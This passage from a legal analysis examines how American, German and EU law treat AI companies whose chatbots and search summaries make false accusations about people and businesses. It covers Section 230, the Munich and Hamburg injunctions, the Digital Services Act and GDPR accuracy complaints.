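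The company can stop repeating the accusation without retraining the model. Volokh suggests a filter that compares each answer with a table of known falsehoods before the user sees it. The filter would sometimes block harmless sentences about the person and sometimes miss the accusation when it is reworded. Volokh accepts this because he would require only reasonable steps, so a company that took them would not be liable even if the accusation appeared again. A company that thought filtering was impossible would have to prove it, and he expects that to be a difficult argument to make when its model can pass the bar exam.

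He supports the argument with two older rules. Under the first, a newsstand is liable for a libel it knows about, and an AI company has more control over its output than a newsstand has over its stock. The second comes from *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court found actual malice partly because nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that might have disproved its story. The Court called this "purposeful avoidance of the truth". A company that ignores a detailed complaint behaves in much the same way.

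Volokh is inclined to exempt the company from investigating when its model accurately reports what a credible newspaper has alleged and the subject says the newspaper is wrong. This is a sensible limit, because people will also complain about true statements. But it only works if someone reads each complaint closely enough to tell whether the source is invented or disputed.

### Whether the rule leads to correction

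When liability depends on what a company knows, the company may have an incentive to avoid learning that its system's statements are false. The Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself, so a developer might leave complaints unread or have its lawyers answer them without telling the engineers. If a court accepted Google's argument about its legal department, developers would have good reason to keep their lawyers and engineers apart.

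Still, deliberately ignoring complaints looks like a poor strategy. *Harte-Hanks* makes it risky even against a public figure, because a jury could see a failure to read complaints as a way of avoiding the truth. The risk is greater against a private person, who need only prove negligence, because an ignored complaint is some of the best evidence of that. A developer cannot choose to receive complaints only from public figures, so the legal advantage of not reading them is small. It is also uncertain while the law remains unclear about whose knowledge counts.

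The more serious weakness is that a company can respond to a complaint without correcting much, as Starbuck's dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows. In August 2024 a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign against the company's diversity policies posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the Capitol riot, Fortune reported. Meta made what it regarded as a fix. Starbuck alleged that in April 2025 Meta's voice feature still said he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the riot. It also said the authorities should consider taking his children away, according to The Daily Signal. He sued that month, settled in August 2025 and went on to advise Meta on political bias in AI. The settlement leaves no ruling for other courts to follow, but it suggests that the lawsuit got more of Meta's attention than the complaint had.

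Keene alleges something similar. He says he complained to Google twice in late May 2025 and again some time after June 27, and that Google apologized privately for an "unknown error". In June 2026 an AI Overview again said that he was serving a life sentence. Others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. Bot Mutiny's list of 2026 statements does not include the accusation that he murdered three women, which he had complained about in 2025. Google may have blocked it, or the system may have stopped producing it. If Google did block it, a filter of the kind Volokh describes would have worked as designed without preventing the four new statements.

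These are allegations by people who are suing or have sued. People whose complaints led to a lasting correction have no reason to go to court, so the cases cannot show how often notice works. They do suggest that when notice fails, it is because the company corrects a particular answer, often in a particular product, without fixing the model that produces the falsehood.

A complaint sharply raises the expected cost of a false answer about a public figure, but only for that person and perhaps only for that accusation. The cheapest response is to block the statement. If its wording keeps changing, the next cheapest is to block the person's name or withdraw the product, as Google did when it removed its Gemma model from one of its services after a senator complained. None of these responses makes the system more accurate about other people, who may not know that it is accusing them of anything.

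Volokh's rule directs effort to specific errors that are already known, and it requires much less than perfection. But he concedes in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that allowing any claims against AI companies will bring many more of them, sound or not. A company facing thousands of letters may find it cheaper to suppress whatever people complain about than to work out who is right. Someone with a real conviction for fraud could then get true statements about it suppressed.

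### Wolf River Electric and its lost contracts

Claimants who are not public figures do not need to prove actual malice, so they depend much less on notice. The best-documented American example is Wolf River Electric, a company that installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 its employees found an AI Overview falsely saying that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, goes through the four web pages that Google cited. Two of them, the attorney general's own announcement and a local news story, were about a suit he had filed against other solar businesses in April 2022, and neither mentioned Wolf River. The others were a newspaper article about hidden fees and a customer's review, and according to Wolf River neither said that the attorney general had sued it.

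Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Following the suggestions produced further versions of the story. In one, the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022 "along with other solar companies". In another, he had sued several solar lenders, including Wolf River, which does not lend money.

PPC Land reported that Wolf River noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts late in 2024, and that former customers said they had backed out after reading about the lawsuit on Google. On March 5, 2025, a customer with a $150,000 contract cancelled for the same reason, even though the chief executive had told him the story was false. Volokh thinks Wolf River's claim is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears to be a private figure and can point to real losses. That cancelled contract, for which the customer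 gave a reason, is better evidence than the company's estimates of its total losses, which are harder to assess. Wolf River told Google in March 2025 that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and by June it was estimating damages of $110 million to $210 million.

So far the courts appear to have ruled only on where the case belongs, not on its merits. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. The plaintiff's letter of March 14 had already shown that enough money was at stake for federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026).

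If one does, Wolf River can argue that Google should have used a specific safeguard, which Walters never argued. A system that cites its sources can check whether they mention the business accused in its answer. Here, searching the four pages for Wolf River's name would have raised doubts about two of them. Experts would have to say whether Google could do this cheaply for every query without losing many accurate answers, but that is a far better question for a court than whether Google knew that AI makes mistakes. Such a negligence claim gives companies a reason to ground their answers in sources before anyone complains, which a rule based on notice does not.

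### Section 230

This analysis holds only if Section 230 does not already protect developers. Google did not base its motion in Starbuck on Section 230, so Adams had no reason to consider it. Under the statute, no provider of an "interactive computer service" shall be treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A developer that wants this protection must therefore show that it runs such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher, and that someone else provided the information. A chatbot or search engine probably meets the first condition and a defamation claim plainly meets the second, so the dispute is about whether someone else provided the information.

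Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service that shares responsibility for a text loses its protection for that text. If courts read this definition very broadly, the statute would protect very little, since every website helps its users publish. Courts therefore ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

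The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. The site matched people looking for somewhere to live. It required them to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings. The court held that Section 230 did not protect these questions, because the site had helped to create the alleged discrimination. Section 230 did protect the site from liability for what users wrote in an open comment box, including discriminatory remarks, because the site had only supplied the space.

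In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), which Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cites in a discussion of AI and Section 230, a court protected Google from liability for a tool that suggested search keywords to advertisers, who still decided what their advertisements said. A modern tool can write the whole advertisement. If a seller types in a false claim that its pills cure diabetes and the tool only tidies the grammar, the seller has supplied what makes the advertisement unlawful. If the seller types only the name of the pills and the tool adds the claim that they cure diabetes, the company behind the tool has contributed the falsehood.

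A hallucinated accusation is like the second advertisement. No other website said that the attorney general had sued Wolf River, so nobody else provided that information. This is the main reason many scholars think Section 230 doesn't cover generated text, and Columbia Journalism Review was already describing a consensus on this in 2023. In a June 2026 post that Spill republished, Volokh says Google could be liable under American law for what its AI produces where it would not be for ordinary search results. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) compares AI and search with social media. A site that shows posts in the order they arrive is close to a carrier, and one that ranks them with an algorithm is harder to classify. An AI Overview is easier to classify than the ranked site because Google supplies the words.

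The contrary argument is that a model only rearranges other people's writing in response to someone else's question. It has some force when the answer accurately repeats a false report. If a newspaper had wrongly said that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and Google had summarized the article faithfully, the accusation would have come from the newspaper. A court might then treat the summary like a search snippet, although Google would still have chosen the words. The argument also works when a user tells a chatbot to write something defamatory. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, regards the user as the speaker in that situation. But the argument fails when the model invents the accusation, because rearranging true sentences into a false one is the contribution that makes the result unlawful.

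Even then, the institute would protect developers unless the claimant had identified the exact prompt and output and explained why the statement was false. There would also have to be concrete harm, and the developer must have failed to act within a reasonable time. This resembles Volokh's rule, but it would apply to private claimants as well. Wolf River could recover nothing for contracts it lost before it complained, and Google would have no legal reason to check its sources until then. Requiring the exact prompt is also a problem when the same accusation keeps returning in different words.

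No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers false statements written by a language model. During the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not be protected, but the Court resolved the case without interpreting the statute. Until there is a ruling, developers cannot safely count on immunity, and a claimant suing over an accusation that a model invented has the stronger argument.

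Congress could settle the matter, but one bill before it would expand AI developers' liability and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over unreasonable designs or inadequate warnings. That would suit an argument like Wolf River's about a missing check. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. It would do little for Google in disputes over what ordinary people read above their search results. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

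## German injunctions against Grok and Google's AI Overviews

American appeals courts have yet to decide whether a generated accusation counts as the developer's own statement or someone else's, but several German courts have ruled on that question. On September 23, 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, to stop spreading a false statement about a campaign group. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop making false accusations against two publishers in its AI Overviews. Neither court considered whether the developer had been careless or awarded damages. The claimants sought injunctions, which are much easier to get in Germany than compensation.

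### The personality right and the order to stop

German civil law protects reputation mainly through the general personality right, which courts derive from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality. Companies and associations have a version of it that protects their standing as businesses and employers. The judges in the Google case went through the rules in detail in LG München I (2026). (LG is short for Landgericht, a regional court.)

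German courts weigh the personality right against freedom of expression, and the result depends heavily on the kind of statement. A statement of fact can be proved or disproved by evidence. People must usually tolerate true statements of fact, however damaging, but not false ones. Opinions get wider protection, though less if they rest on false facts. When a factual claim damages someone's reputation, the defendant has to show that it is true, whereas in Georgia the claimant has to prove that it is false. The German rule is awkward for developers, which usually have no evidence of their own about the people their systems describe.

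A claimant can seek an injunction against any *Störer* ("disturber"), meaning anyone who caused the interference or whose conduct gives reason to fear one. Fault is irrelevant because the order concerns the future. If a search engine keeps displaying a false claim that someone is a fraud, that person needs it to stop whether or not an engineer was careless. However, the Civil Code generally allows damages only for intentional or negligent harm.

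Direct disturbers cause the interference by their own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a libel. Indirect disturbers willingly contribute to someone else's interference, for example by supporting it when they had the legal power to prevent it. A company that hosts another person's blog may be an indirect disturber. An English translation of the Munich judgment, Munich Regional Court I (2026), uses the term "vicarious liability" for indirect responsibility, but the idea has little to do with employers' liability for their staff.

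In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied this distinction to search engines. An operator that only helps users find other people's pages is at most an indirect disturber. It has to act only after someone gives it specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. It becomes a direct disturber if it adopts the content as its own, meaning that a sensible average user would think it had accepted responsibility for what the pages say. The court warned judges to be cautious about finding that an operator has adopted content.

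The Hamburg and Munich rulings came from interim proceedings, which are fast and rely on provisional evidence such as sworn statements. The claimant must show urgency and a risk of repetition. To end that risk, the defendant normally has to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statement appears again, because removing the statement is not usually enough.

### Campact v. xAI

Campact is a German association that runs political campaigns. On August 6, 2025, Grok's public account on X replied to a user with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. According to the entry for Campact, a high share of its money was federal and the group was politically active. The post cited a television news program and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any money from the state, directly or indirectly. xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered nothing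 to show that the funding claim was true, so the judges treated it as false.

In LG Hamburg (2025), the judges based their jurisdiction on the post's audience, not on where xAI has its offices or computers. The post was in German, appeared under another German post, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Because it was still online, the judges considered the matter urgent and decided without a hearing.

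The judges dealt only briefly with the fact that an AI system had written the post. They rejected the idea that X users would therefore not take its statements as fact. They expected users to give the statements particular weight because Grok describes its statements as based on facts. They held xAI responsible as operator of the account and found that it had "in any event" adopted the statement by presenting it there.

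In Hamburg, Grok's statements to users about its own reliability counted against its developer. This is nearly the reverse of Walters, where OpenAI's warnings helped its defense. The facts also differ, because Riehl read the accusation in a private session, whereas anyone on X could read Grok's post.

The order is a weak precedent because xAI did not contest the facts and the court gave little reasoning. The words "in any event" also leave open whether the post was xAI's own statement from the start or outside content that xAI adopted as its own. If the public account was essential to the result, the order may not apply to private chats, although a developer presents those answers under its own brand too.

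xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of up to six months. The ban covers only the passages that the judges underlined in the post. They valued the dispute at €10,000, a figure that determines court and lawyers' fees in Germany, so the order itself cost xAI little. Repeating the statement could cost far more.

### The Munich searches

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The parent company sells through the online shop Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam. On January 20, 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. A second search on January 26 produced another overview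 that also began with "Yes" and reported signs of fraud.

The overviews also listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. Between them, they contained allegations that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, changed names to avoid identification and demanded payment from people who had already paid. According to one, the publishing house sent bills based on telephone calls that had never taken place. Both cited a law firm's warning about a different business, in an article that did not mention the publishers. Google's system had applied information about someone else to the publishers, as it did with Ashley MacIsaac.

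On February 2, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop and sign an undertaking. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form. According to the publishers, a search on February 10 still produced an overview with similar main points. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

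Later overviews were different, and some included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business, which is more useful than just deleting the accusation. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued that there was no longer a risk of repetition. The judges disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking and, by its own account, could not rule out that the accusations would return.

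### Why the overview was Google's own statement

The judges held that Google was a direct disturber, rejecting its argument that it was at most an indirect one because its search engine automatically displayed information from other people's websites. The overview answered the question in its own words, sorted the material under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages, and gave advice. More importantly, it connected the publishers with the other business and claimed that they often changed their names, and neither claim appeared on any linked page. The judges attributed the result to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

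The judges explained why the 2018 rule for search engines did not help Google. That rule exists because a search engine operator usually has no contact with whoever wrote the pages it lists and cannot investigate their content. Search engines are also essential for using the internet, and a general duty to check every page could make them impossible to run. Neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because Google can compare its own text with the underlying pages without contacting anyone, and people can find information through ordinary links without an overview. Google asserted at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

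Google also relied unsuccessfully on a 2013 ruling on search suggestions, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that an operator is in principle responsible for its suggestions but usually has to act only once it knows of the problem. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond a suggestion because it answers a question instead of proposing one.

They were also concerned about a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious errors, nobody would be responsible for a false accusation that took some investigation to disprove. This argument is strong when the AI invented the claim, but weaker when a website has made the same accusation, because the victim can then sue the website.

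The judgment nevertheless extends beyond invented claims. Google submitted customer reviews and forum posts complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions, unjustified payment demands and poor service. The judges replied that anonymous reviews did not prove the accusations, and that Google had adopted the accusations by basing its own statements on them. A developer that turns "two customers complained that nobody answered the telephone" into "the company cannot be reached by telephone" may therefore have to prove the second statement. This gives developers a reason to attribute claims to their sources instead of asserting them, which would also give readers a more accurate picture.

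The judges classified the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion, which would normally have given Google more protection. But the opinion rested mainly on the false connection with the other business. It also came from an algorithm and didn't express any person's conviction, so the judges treated it primarily as part of Google's commercial activity. The ruling leaves room for developers to make free speech arguments, but gives those arguments less weight than some American courts have in cases about automated search results.

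The publishers won only part of their case. The judges refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection company, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publishers had not shown that it was false. They also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but that neither overview contained. Google had to pay 80 percent of the court costs.

### The Digital Services Act

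Google might still have escaped liability under EU law. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, limits the liability of intermediaries for information that users provide. Article 4 protects services that merely transmit it, such as internet access providers. Article 5 covers temporary copies made to speed up transmission. Article 6 protects hosts, which store information for users, as long as they do not know that it is illegal and act promptly once they find out.

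The hosting argument failed because Google had done more than store other people's information. The judges also refused to extend a notice-and-takedown rule for search engines to the overview, since Google was responsible for its text. Even a successful hosting defense might not have prevented an injunction, because Article 6 mainly limits damages and penalties for what users post. It allows national courts to order a service to end or prevent a violation, and the judges read this as preserving the German injunction.

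Two German law professors, Jan Oster and Christoph Busch, reached a similar conclusion in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (2026), an opinion for the German media authorities. They regard AI answers as generally the provider's own content. They think this is clearest for hallucinations, but that rewriting, condensing and mixing real sources also supports this view. They make an exception where users can clearly see that the system is only reproducing someone else's content. On their reading, the wording of Articles 4 to 6 excludes AI answers because those articles cover only information provided by a user.

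The argument from the wording is persuasive. The person who searched for the publishers entered a name and the word "scam", and the overview's claims did not appear on the websites that Google consulted. The argument is less decisive when an answer quotes a website exactly, and Oster and Busch make an exception for roughly that case.

Oster and Busch also warn that if an AI search engine's answers are not user content, claimants would have a stronger case in court but might lose the right to a formal complaints procedure that they have against hosts. An AI search engine can count as an online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but the Act does not make clear how such services fit among the intermediaries it regulates. Oster and Busch recommend that the EU clarify which liability rules and duties of care should apply.

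### Source links and AI labels

Google also argued that the overview's links let readers see that it relied on other people's pages. The overview was labelled "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI), and Google's lawyers told the judges that users know they should not trust AI blindly and must check the links.

The judges accepted that users could check the overview's claims but held that this does not normally remove responsibility for a false statement. German courts apply the same principle to newspaper front pages, where a headline that makes a complete claim of its own can violate someone's rights even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview likewise made sense by itself and gave no indication that it might be unreliable.

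They also pointed out that Google presented the overview as a useful way to get information. Much of that usefulness would disappear if readers had to treat it as unreliable and check every link. This answers the defense that worked in Georgia well. A developer can reasonably ask for some caution, but it cannot promote a summary as a way to save reading and also expect people to read all the sources before believing it.

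An explicit warning that the overview may confuse companies with similar names might be a better defense, because the judges relied partly on the absence of any such hint. But their main principle would still be an obstacle to this defense.

### When the duty to check begins

The judges were less definite about what a developer must do before anyone complains. If Google is a direct disturber, no complaint should be needed. But the judges suggested that Google might have to check a statement only after someone had pointed out that it could be unlawful. They did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form, but they rejected the rule that only obvious violations count.

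On September 24, 2026, a court in Aachen followed the Munich judgment in a case about AI Mode, the part of Google Search where an AI system writes full answers and users can ask follow-up questions. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the claimant was a doctor who had recently left his position at a university hospital. On August 28, a colleague told him that when someone searched for his name together with a word for suspension from duties, AI Mode said his employer had suspended him, a criminal court had convicted him and he had been involved in several employment disputes. The events concerned another former professor.

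The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter of September 15 also failed. The judges then issued an injunction without hearing Google, according to *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, a report by the law firm Löffel Abrar. This was less than four weeks after the doctor learned of the answer. Like the Munich judges, they held Google responsible because AI Mode makes new statements, but they also relied on the doctor's two complaints. Löffel Abrar therefore describes the ruling as covering cases in which Google has specific notice and does nothing.

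The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. This may be true in his case, but asking the AI is a poor general test. A chatbot may agree with an objection simply because the user has made it, even if the original statement was accurate. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges proposed, is more reliable. Here someone would have had to notice that the sources described a different professor.

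Whether notice is strictly necessary probably has limited practical importance, because claimants have good reason to complain first anyway. A German defendant sued without warning can usually avoid paying the costs of the lawsuit by giving in immediately. Before a complaint, an injunction adds little to the expected cost of a false answer. After one, the developer must check the accusation even if the error is not obvious, and can face a court order within weeks if it doesn't. Starbuck, by contrast, must still prove actual malice despite his complaints.

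### Penalties and reach

The Munich order carries the same maximum penalties as the Hamburg one. If Google did not pay a fine, a court could order the detention of its managers for up to two years in total. A court would set the actual penalty after a breach. German courts impose such fines only for culpable breaches, so fault becomes relevant again at this stage. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution could defend itself even if its system repeated an accusation.

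The order describes each accusation by its content but ties the ban to the two overviews. German courts usually extend this kind of order to later statements with the same core meaning, so changing a few words would not be enough to comply. An entirely new accusation of fraud might fall outside the order, so it does not guarantee the claimant accurate answers. Google's safest response may be to show no overview when someone searches for the publishers.

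Google asked the judges to limit the ban to Germany, but they refused. Under EU rules on jurisdiction, victims of an online publication can sue in the member state where their interests are centered, which for these publishers was Germany. Other member states must in principle recognize the judgment. The judges inferred from this that their order should apply beyond Germany. They did not discuss countries outside the EU, where enforcement depends on other rules.

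### The Frankfurt and Berlin rulings

A Frankfurt court had considered false AI Overviews in September 2025, eight months before the Munich judgment. It dismissed the claim but accepted that false AI text could in principle obstruct competition, which would let companies challenge it under antitrust law, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains. The concern is that users who find an answer in Google's summary no longer visit the websites below it. If the summary is wrong, a business may lose customers because of an error on a page the business cannot avoid.

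The Frankfurt approach is compatible with the Munich one but differs in scope. This kind of antitrust law restricts companies with market power, so it may help against Google but not against a small chatbot developer. It also protects competition rather than reputation, so it is better suited to a clinic that loses patients than to a doctor whom an AI system calls a criminal.

The Berlin ruling is harder to reconcile with the Munich judgment. On June 1, 2026, four days after Munich, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's application against AI Overviews and AI Mode. When users asked for "fragrance twins", meaning cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes, Google's systems listed them and linked to their sellers. The company relied on its EU trademark rights and on unfair competition law.

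A trademark owner can stop another business only if that business itself uses the mark. Under EU case law, the business must actively use the mark, control that use, and make the mark part of its own commercial communication. LG Berlin II (2026) held that Google did not meet this test. A reasonably attentive user would not connect Google's search engine with the perfumes it mentioned, even where advertisements for imitations appeared above the overview. The competition law claim failed because Google and the perfume company were not competitors.

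So far, the different causes of action explain the different results. An overview can be Google's own statement without making Google a user of every trademark it mentions, just as a newspaper can write about a perfume without selling it. The facts also differed, because the perfume company did not complain of an invented accusation. It also made clear that its case did not depend on Google ignoring a complaint, so the Berlin judges did not have to consider whether Google should have acted after notice.

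The Berlin judges went further than the trademark claim required. They found that Google did not present the texts as its own content and had not adopted them. In their view, users understand an overview as a new format for search results and do not expect Google to create content, and no disclaimer is necessary. The Munich judges, however, thought an overview was an independent statement that readers had no reason to check. They also held Google responsible because it influenced its algorithms, while the Berlin judges held that Google did not determine the content because the overviews depended entirely on what other people had published.

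The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), considers the core legal question essentially the same in both cases: when a platform must treat AI output as its own statement. This accurately describes the conflict in the reasoning but understates how much the trademark test contributed to the result in Berlin.

Where the rulings conflict, the Munich court has the better argument for false output. The Berlin court described how the AI calculates likely sequences of words and generates a new text for every query, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the content depends only on third parties. That conclusion may be close enough to the truth when a system accurately lists perfumes from the linked websites, but it cannot explain an accusation that appears on none of them.

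### How far the German rulings speak for the EU

Google publicly contested the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No decision on an appeal appears to have been published, and the *Germany* entry in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the injunction as in force. Even a successful appeal would leave the law uncertain, because interim proceedings cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice. That court could rule only if one of the parties brought an ordinary lawsuit.

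For now, all these rulings come from regional courts, which do not bind one another. A court in another German city could accept the Berlin court's view of what users understand, or it could follow the Munich court but require notice in every case.

Courts in other EU countries are even freer to reach a different result. An EU regulation determines which country's law applies to many civil wrongs, but it excludes violations of personality rights. The Munich judges therefore used a German rule to choose German law. An Irish or French court would apply its own rules and might require fault or assess the harm differently. It would have to recognize the Munich order against Google if the conditions for recognition were met, but it could decide a new case differently.

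The interpretation of the Digital Services Act matters beyond Germany because the Act applies in every member state. If AI answers are not information provided by users, developers cannot rely on Articles 4 to 6 anywhere in the EU. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. Its first case on generative AI concerns the rights of press publishers. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, concluded that answers from Google's Gemini can infringe those rights, as dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reports. His opinion does not bind the judges, and a ruling on publishers' rights would not decide who is responsible for a false accusation.

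## The Holmen complaint: accuracy under European data protection law

Unlike the national rules behind the German injunctions, EU data protection law lets people complain about a false statement without showing harm to their reputation. Norway is outside the EU but has adopted the same law. On March 20, 2025, the campaign group noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to act against OpenAI because ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as the convicted killer of two of his sons.

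Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons. He holds no public office and has never been charged with a crime. When he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder the third. In its complaint, noyb (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT got his home town and number of sons right, and that the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. Such details would make the story more believable to people who knew the family. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen said he was most afraid that "someone could read this output and believe it is true".

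The complaint did not name anyone else who had read the answer, so Holmen would have had trouble suing for defamation. He contacted OpenAI but received only a standard reply. On his behalf, noyb then asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and to fine-tune its model (train it further) so that it would produce accurate results about him. The group also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

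### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, whether true or false. Its main duties fall on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to use the data. In noyb's view, OpenAI is the controller of what ChatGPT writes about people.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given the purpose for which it uses the data. The controller does not have to guarantee that every statement is true, but under Article 5(2) it must be able to show that it complied. In Georgia, by contrast, Walters lost on negligence partly because he had no evidence of what OpenAI should have done differently.

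Individuals can also ask what data a controller holds about them and where it came from (Article 15), have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16), and have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful use (Article 17). Article 82, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025), entitles anyone who suffers damage from a breach to compensation, including non-material damage such as distress. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage. Regulators can order a controller to comply and can fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

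### A wrong birthday with no record behind it

These rights suit a customer database well. If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, an employee can find the entry, correct it and confirm that the old date is gone. An earlier complaint by noyb shows how much harder this is with a language model.

On April 29, 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date when asked for his birthday. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date because the company had no way to correct it. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

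When someone asks for Schrems's birthday, a model generates a date from a very large number of numerical values rather than looking it up in a record. The model that gave Kalai three different birthdays in three attempts had no single wrong date to replace. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's numerical values count as personal data. The text of an answer about a named person clearly does, but by the time that person complains, the only stored copy may be in a user's chat history.

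The training data are not much easier to correct. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used for training. They later complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to its Irish counterpart, the Data Protection Commission. The commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the person its training data are unstructured and not indexed by person. OpenAI said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no trace of this person's, but that such a search would not find every passing mention. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The commission closed the case after the complainant did not respond to its last letter.

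Even a perfect search of the training data might not have helped Holmen. The data probably contained no claim that he had killed his sons, because no such crime took place. ChatGPT could have combined true details about him with the typical content of news reports about murders. In that case, its answer could be false even if every sentence in the training data were accurate, and OpenAI would find nothing there to rectify.

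### Whether a warning, a block or retraining is enough

OpenAI tells users that "[o]utput may not always be accurate". The best argument that this warning is relevant to the accuracy duty is that accuracy depends on purpose. If a user asks for a short story in which a neighbor robs a bank, the text is not inaccurate just because no robbery happened. OpenAI might similarly argue that it offers ChatGPT's answers as likely text for users to check, not as a reference work.

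That argument is weak for a factual question like Holmen's, about who someone is. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, objects that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. The wording of Article 5(1)(d) supports this objection because it requires the controller to erase or rectify inaccurate data. A warning may reduce the harm if it makes a reader doubt the story, but it does not erase or rectify the data.

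However, noyb goes too far when it treats OpenAI's warning as an admission that its model cannot comply with the law. OpenAI could admit that errors occur and still have taken every reasonable step to prevent them. In its complaint, noyb also infers a breach from the false answer without identifying a reasonable step that OpenAI failed to take. The regulator could supply this missing information by requiring OpenAI to show what it had done.

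A block is more effective than a warning because it stops the false statement from reaching anyone who uses the person's name. For someone like Holmen, who has no public role, that may be enough. It would be a poor remedy for Schrems, since users would also lose accurate information about his work. A block on his name might also miss questions that don't use it, such as a request for the birthday of noyb's founder. However, a block is closer to erasure than to rectification, and Schrems had asked for both.

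Retraining also has problems. Removing Holmen's details from the training data would not necessarily stop the model from inventing a story about him, and could make invention more likely because the model would have less information about him. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer Holmen's original question correctly without fixing its answers to differently worded ones. To supply an accurate biography, OpenAI would have to collect more information about a private man who objects to what it already does with his data.

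OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. In its complaint, noyb acknowledges that a newer model with web search may be less likely to repeat the story. But noyb maintains that the false data may still be in the model, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). If the accuracy duty applies only to answers, checking them against web pages could satisfy it. If it also applies to the model's parameters, web search would not remedy the breach, and a developer might have to retrain the model at great expense after a single complaint.

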